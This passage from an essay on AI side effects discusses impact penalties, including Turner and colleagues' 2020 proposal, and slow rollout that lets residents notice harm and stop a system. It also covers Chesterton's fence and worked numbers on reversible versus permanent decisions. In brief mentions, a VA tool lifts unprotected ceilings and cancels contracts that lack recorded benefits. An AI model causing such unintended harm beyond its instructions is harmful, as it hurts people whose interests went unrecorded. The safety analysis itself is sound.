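| 0.22 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.47 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |

A weak penalty doesn't change the outcome, and a strong one stops the system from doing anything. The middle value works very well, but to choose it you must already know roughly what the unrecorded use is worth. The system must also detect when y changes. It can do so in the example because y is whatever remains of the budget, but it has no such measure of gossip. A penalty would have helped more with the VA's ceiling lifts, which were on record but not protected by the model's instructions.

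Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020) proposed a penalty that needs no list of what matters. It discourages actions that greatly change the system's ability to pursue a range of other goals, even randomly chosen ones. This can prevent much accidental damage, but only to things in the system's model of the world. Any such penalty also protects bad arrangements. For example, it would discourage a reviewer from breaking the secret society's hold on Gaodianzi's market.

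The other proposal is to change the world slowly and let people revise the objective as effects appear. Suppose the system moves one unit a year from y to x. The true value rises for four years and starts to fall in the fifth. If residents notice at once, they can stop the system with almost no loss. If the harm takes three years to show, they will notice in the eighth year, when x is 9 and the true value has fallen back to its starting level of 4.00. They then have to undo several years of changes, which may no longer be possible.

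Revision also depends on who complains. A shopkeeper will quickly report that a new rule has cost him sales, but a family that has lost touch with its neighbours may never connect this with a lender it does not use. Officials would have to ask such families directly, and time their questions to how slowly the harm appears.

### Who has to prove what

Even after this work, a reviewer may not know whether an arrangement does anything important. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The VA's tool put it on those who wanted to keep a contract, since it treated missing evidence of a benefit as a reason to cancel.

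In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a man who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton argued that the man might be allowed to destroy the fence only after he finds out what it is for. This is good advice when a reviewer has looked only at a spreadsheet, because failing to see a use there is very weak evidence that none exists.

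As a strict rule, though, it would protect almost any status quo. A fence with no use would stay up forever, because nobody could discover what it is for. Many customs were never designed for a purpose. People harmed by a custom, such as workers whom a caste network excludes, must also wait while others investigate. And the rule doesn't protect a custom that fades because people take up something new.

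A more practical rule is to require stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse. Suppose closing a market saves 100 a year but might also end hidden benefits worth 400 a year. Over 20 years, closing it gains 2,000 if the benefits do not exist and loses 6,000 if they do. A permanent closure is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of hidden benefits is below 25 percent. Now suppose the district would discover a mistake within two years and could reopen the market for 200. The loss from a mistake falls to 800, and closing is worthwhile if the chance is below about 71 percent.

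The same doubts can therefore justify a trial closure but rule out selling the land. To judge whether a closure could be reversed, the reviewer can ask whether the traders will still have their capital and live nearby in two years, and whether anyone with influence will want them back.

A trial that the district can reverse may still do lasting harm to the people who live there. A family that sells its ox in the second year of the trial does not get it back when the market reopens. If such harm comes to 400, the total loss from a mistake is 1,200 and the break-even chance falls from 71 to about 63 percent.
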